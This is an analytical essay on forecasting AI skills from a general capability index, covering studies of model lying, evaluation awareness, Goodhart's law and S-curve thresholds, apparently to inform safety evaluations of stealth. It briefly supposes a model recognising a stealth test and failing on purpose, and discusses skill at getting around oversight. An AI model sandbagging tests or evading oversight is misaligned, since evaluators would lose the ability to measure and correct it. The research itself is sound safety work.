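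Size is a much better candidate for the common cause. The seven Qwen2.5 models share a release date and a developer and differ mainly in size, and their correlation is the highest in the table. We can hold size roughly constant by taking only the six models with 67 to 72 billion parameters. Among these, capability and lying correlate at 0.74, but removing Llama 2 70B changes the correlation to −0.89, so this sample can't show whether lying rises with capability among models of equal size.

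The intervals are also too narrow, because 21 of the 32 models belong to the Llama and Qwen lines and are far from independent. Measuring capability by accuracy on the same benchmark is another weakness, since any remaining quirk in how the test establishes beliefs could affect both scores.

In a later comparison, by contrast, models that scored higher on two of three capability benchmarks tended to lie less. *smarter models lie less*, a LessWrong post, compared scores on those benchmarks with honesty scores from the public leaderboard of *The MASK Benchmark*. Honesty had a correlation of 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (interval 0.23 to 0.70) and 0.47 with LiveBench (interval 0.15 to 0.71). Its correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was 0.15, which is consistent with zero.

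The two results can both be right. The leaderboard comparison could only include models on the capability leaderboards, which mostly cover leading models, while much of the correlation across the 32 models comes from small ones. Developers may also have put more effort into training newer models to be honest. The post suggests that the amount of training on human feedback could be a common cause. In either case, someone who extended the original trend to more capable models would have predicted the wrong direction.

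The studies of evaluation awareness do not yet allow the same calculation for an ability. Li and colleagues tested only 12 models, and Nayan and colleagues adjusted for size but had no capability index. A useful dataset would pair each model's score on one ability test with its release date, its training compute and a capability index that excludes the test. It would include models of several sizes from each of many developers, all released within the same few months, so that an analyst could separate the effects of size and training recipe. Like any within-generation comparison, it would need dozens of independent models. Evaluators would also have to choose questions separately for each model, as Li and colleagues did, or differences in how well the questions suit each model could be mistaken for differences in ability.

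## Prediction over time and whether a past correlation will persist

A capability index could help forecast a skill even if nobody knows why the two correlate. Most published tests check either how fast the index changes or how it relates to other scores, but not both. Few predict the scores of models that did not yet exist.

### How well indices have predicted

A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in Zhu's four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, while release date and model scale explained 46%. The average therefore contains information about these skills that date and scale don't, although that information could come from an unmeasured input, such as better training data. Using three factors raised the figure to 81%, but the result reversed with decision trees, and the reversal was about five times as large as this gain in squared error.

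Zhu tested prediction across benchmarks but not over time. All the scores come from a single day, and Zhu did not split the models by release date, so a newer model's scores could help predict an older model's. Zhu also kept the other three benchmarks of professional work among the predictors, which probably made each prediction easier.

Kearns tried to predict high scores from low ones. He hid one of 19 subtasks, estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to learn how it depended on those capabilities. He then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his structured capabilities model, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, and one subtask, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of it.

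The averages also hide large differences between skills. With Kearns's own model, the error was 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 on Temporal Sequences. Someone forecasting a single skill can't tell in advance which of these it will resemble. (Part of the error comes from the way Kearns split the data. The top fifth of scores on any test includes some lucky ones, which every method will tend to underpredict.)

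In 2024, Ruan and colleagues made an early attempt to forecast the performance of stronger models from that of weaker ones. They fitted curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how 30 larger models would do on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. Principal components of ordinary benchmark scores gave much better predictions than compute did, probably because some model families use compute more efficiently than others. The same method accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, but that test held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on another.

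To test their formulas over time, Ruan and colleagues published them in May 2024 and then checked them on 20 newer models collected by 1 September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well. However, the test covered only four months, when developers mostly continued with the same approach, and it ended just before reasoning models arrived. The formulas also needed each new model's ordinary benchmark scores as input, so the test could not show how soon models would reach a given level.

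Ho and colleagues tested how steadily the index itself rises. They fitted a straight line to the leading models up to September 2024, a cutoff they deliberately chose as the least favourable for the forecast. The line slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of reasoning models. A separate search for a change of pace found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. This date is uncertain, because the search method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

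A small error in forecasting the index can become a large error in predicting a skill. Ho and colleagues converted their index into METR's time horizon, and the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under their formula, each extra unit of the index multiplies the horizon by about 40. A forecaster who expected the index to rise by 0.35 units a year when it rose by 0.69 would underestimate it by 0.34 units after a year, and the predicted horizon would be too short by a factor of 3.5. The researchers validated the conversion on randomly chosen models, not on later ones, so any change in the conversion over time would be a further source of error.

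| Test | What it predicts | Crosses benchmarks? | Crosses time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Each benchmark from the other eleven | Yes | No |
| Kearns | Top fifth of scores on a hidden subtask | Yes | No |
| Ruan and colleagues, existing models | Stronger models from weaker ones | Yes | No |
| Ruan and colleagues, published formulas | 20 newer models | Yes | Yes, four months |
| Ho and colleagues, index trend | Index scores of leading models | No | Yes, about a year |

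Only the published formulas predict across both benchmarks and time, and none of the skills predicted in these tests was chosen for its relevance to scheming.

### What has to stay the same

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast leaves out what drives the trend. Slower growth in compute could slow the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Either change could also alter the relationship between the index and a skill, because that relationship depends on the mix of inputs that developers happened to use.

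Suppose that compute and algorithms improve by Δ*c* and Δ*m* over some period. The weights *a* describe how much each input raises the index, and the weights *b* describe how much it raises the skill. If the effects simply add up, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in skill}}{\text{gain in index}} = \frac{b_c\,\Delta c + b_m\,\Delta m}{a_c\,\Delta c + a_m\,\Delta m}$$

This ratio stays constant if developers keep improving compute and algorithms in the same proportions. Even if those proportions change, it stays constant as long as *b* divided by *a* is the same for both inputs. That would be the case if a single ability were behind both scores, because every input would affect the scores only through that ability.

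The ratio of skill gains to index gains can change, as with factual recall, which improves with model size but hardly at all with release date. Ho and colleagues estimate that the index of leading models rises by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms alone would raise it by about 0.30 (the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5). If compute supplies the other 0.25, and a recall test gains 10 points a year, 9 from compute and 1 from algorithms, then recall in past models would have risen steadily by about 18 points per index unit. If compute then stopped growing, the index would still rise by 0.30 units a year. A forecaster using the past ratio would expect recall to gain about 5.5 points a year, but it would gain only 1 point.

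The next table compares three explanations of a past correlation. It assumes that the index does not include the skill test.

| Change | One ability | Separately trained skills | Skills that help one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rises alone | Skill and index rise in the usual ratio | Each rises only as far as compute helps it, so the ratio can change | Both rise, and shared gains limit the change in the ratio |
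| Training for the skill stops, but other training continues | Skill keeps rising with the index | Skill stalls while the index rises | Skill keeps rising, but more slowly |
| A developer targets the skill | Skill rises only if the index rises too | Skill rises and the index stays put | Skill rises a lot and the index a little |
| A developer suppresses the skill | Skill falls only if the index falls too | Skill falls and the index stays put | Skill falls a lot and the index a little |

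The mutualism model with 16 skills gives rough estimates for the last column. If the limits of 15 skills rise by one point and the limit of the last stays fixed, those 15 skills gain 3.8 points each and the neglected one gains 2.9, about three quarters as much, without any training of its own. But if a developer trains only one skill, each of the others gains a sixth as much as the trained skill. When skills help one another, a correlation is therefore much more likely to persist if developers neglect a skill than if they target it.

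Suppression is hard to interpret because a developer can lower a test score without removing the ability. For example, a model might learn to refuse a certain kind of task but still be able to do it. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on similar tasks, as in the equal fine-tuning experiments, could help show whether the ability remains.

Even separately trained skills could keep rising together for a long time. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, argues that developers in his "contingent" world could keep improving every benchmark as long as they had the right training data and enough compute. They would have to pay for each improvement, so general progress would depend on continued growth and investment. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a falling share for the first component, which, if real, would be an early sign that developers are specialising instead.

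This argument works best for skills that customers want. Customers pay for better programming, so developers will probably keep buying programming data. Few customers would pay for a model that is good at getting around oversight. If skills are mostly separate, that skill would improve only as a side effect of other training, such as training on long tasks with tools. Developers also have a good reason to train against it.

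### When people act on the correlation

The economist Robert Lucas examined a similar problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). In past data, high inflation had tended to accompany low unemployment, and some economic models treated this as a trade-off that governments could use. But the data reflected decisions people made under past policies. If a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and the gain in employment fades. Lucas concluded that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another. Keynesian economists disputed how much this explained why inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s, but his warning applies wherever people adjust to a policy.

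AI developers adjust too. Suppose a regulator required expensive safeguards for any model with an ECI above 170. A developer could then work on skills that the index doesn't measure and release a model at 169 that was more capable than past models at that level. If the rule used a stealth test instead, the developer could train against the test. In both cases the correlation would weaken because people had started to rely on it.

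This is close to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism needs only an imperfect correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If an index and a skill correlate at 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on the index should be only 1.6 standard deviations above average on the skill. A fitted line already allows for this, so the mechanism does little harm to a forecast.

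The extremal mechanism is more worrying because it applies when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A forecast about the next leading model is nearly always an extrapolation, because that model will probably have a higher index than any model in the data.

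*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in the causal mechanism, the measure does not cause the goal, so changing one may not change the other. For example, a developer that raises its model's index by improving only mathematics might leave stealth unchanged. In the adversarial mechanism, someone games the measure, as when a developer buys training material that resembles the benchmarks in the index. In a stealth test, the model itself could be the adversary if it recognised the test and failed on purpose.

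*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing a measure ruins it depends on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed. When very large gaps are fairly common, the highest scores may come mostly from the gaps, and optimizing the measure further can become useless or even harmful. An index that averages dozens of benchmarks offers some protection, because a developer would have to inflate many scores to create a large gap, but this protection is much weaker for a model with only four scores.

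### A precedent from image recognition

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a similar correlation in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 image classifiers and tested them on both familiar and shifted images. Familiar images came from the same source as the training data. Shifted images differed from that data, for example by coming from a new collection, a later year or a camera in another place.

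After a transformation that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, models' accuracies on the original test and on a new test often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy on the original test explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a new version of it. For models tested on satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

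Miller and colleagues also changed the inputs one at a time. Models stayed on the same line whether they differed in size, training time or the share of the CIFAR-10 training data they had seen, which ranged from 1% to 80%. This is much better evidence than a pooled correlation, because it shows that several inputs moved the two scores in the same ratio. The researchers suggested that improving accuracy on familiar images reliably improves accuracy on shifted ones, but left open whether this is the only or best way to improve it.

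There were also exceptions. In wildlife photographs, models first trained on a large general collection of images followed a different line from models trained from scratch. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue samples that models check for tumours, classifiers that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (guessing) to 95% accurate on samples from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at Camelyon17 more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained extra versions that had to rely on different features of the images. Among versions of a single network, higher accuracy on familiar hospitals often went with lower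 accuracy on the new one. They also found inverse correlations, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

One explanation is that some features help a classifier on familiar images but mislead it on new ones. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will then do worse on photographs of cows on beaches. Further training can make it rely more on grass.

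Earlier studies could miss the inverse pattern because they sampled too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared. Released language models may be a narrow sample too, since developers copy one another's methods and rarely release a model that is strong in one area and very weak in others. A correlation may therefore have no exceptions only because nobody has built a model that breaks it yet. The image tests were also an easier case than stealth, because both measured the same task.

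### Ceilings and thresholds

One score can also stop tracking the other even when a single ability drives both, because scores flatten out near the bottom and the top of a test.

The ECI's own S-curve shows how misleading this can be. Take an invented stealth test with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2:

| ECI | Expected score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 2% | |
| 155 | 12% | 10 points |
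| 165 | 50% | 38 points |
| 175 | 88% | 38 points |
| 185 | 98% | 10 points |

The ability behind the scores rises evenly throughout, but a straight line through the first two rows predicts a score of 22% at an ECI of 165, less than half the true score. A line through the two middle gains would predict 126% at an ECI of 185.

Tasks with many steps have especially sharp thresholds. If a model must complete 20 steps without a mistake and has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who records only complete successes may see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

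Ruan and colleagues found that some apparent jumps in scores were smooth curves that earlier researchers had measured with too few models. With more models, they could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply, even from models only slightly better than guessing. Such predictions require good measurements of the start of the curve.

New safety tests may not provide enough data to predict when models will reach a given score. Suppose that a stealth test has 50 questions and that the only models tested so far have ECI scores of 150 and 155. A curve with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.2 predicts about one and two correct answers for these models. A curve with a difficulty of 185 and a slope of 0.13 predicts about half an answer and one answer. Two such results are not enough to distinguish the curves, but the first curve reaches 50% at an ECI score of 170 and the second at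 185. If ECI scores rise by 14 points a year, models would reach those two scores about 13 months apart.

Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them. A similar error in a safety forecast would be dangerous, since models would pass the test earlier than expected.

Analysts can reduce the problem by fitting S-curves or by transforming scores, as Kearns and Miller and colleagues did. Neither method recovers information from a test that every model fails or every model passes. Evaluators can get more information from an almost impossible test by adding easier questions or by scoring the separate steps of a long task.

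### Forecasting without a causal explanation

Someone who uses an index to forecast may reply that causes don't matter. A falling barometer predicts storms, although pushing the needle up wouldn't prevent one. Similarly, an index could predict stealth well even if the two are correlated only because they share the same inputs.

In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economist Herschel Grossman distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from counterfactuals about what would happen under a different policy. Forecasting the next model's score on a test may require only a stable correlation, but estimating what it would score if its developer stopped training on long tasks requires a causal account, because no such change occurred in the data behind the past correlation.

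Grossman also argues that modelling how policymakers choose their policies can improve forecasts. Similarly, a forecaster of AI skills could study what developers are likely to do next. If developers are moving money from larger training runs to reinforcement learning on software tasks, past models that got most of their gains from larger runs are a poor guide to future ones, even if the forecaster isn't trying to influence developers' plans.

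Prediction without a causal account is therefore most reliable over a few months, for models built much like recent ones, and on tests where scores are not close to zero or the maximum. The forecast must also give developers no reason to change what they train. The published formulas from May 2024 passed a test under roughly these conditions. A forecast of stealth several years ahead would not meet most of them, since training methods will probably change and developers may work directly on the skill.

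Forecasters can check whether conditions have changed by recording predictions in advance, as Ruan and colleagues did. For each new model, forecasters can write down the score that its index implies, with an error range, before anyone runs the skill test. One miss could be bad luck, but if models from several developers all beat their predictions, the old relation has probably shifted. If only one developer's models do, that developer's training is the first thing to check.
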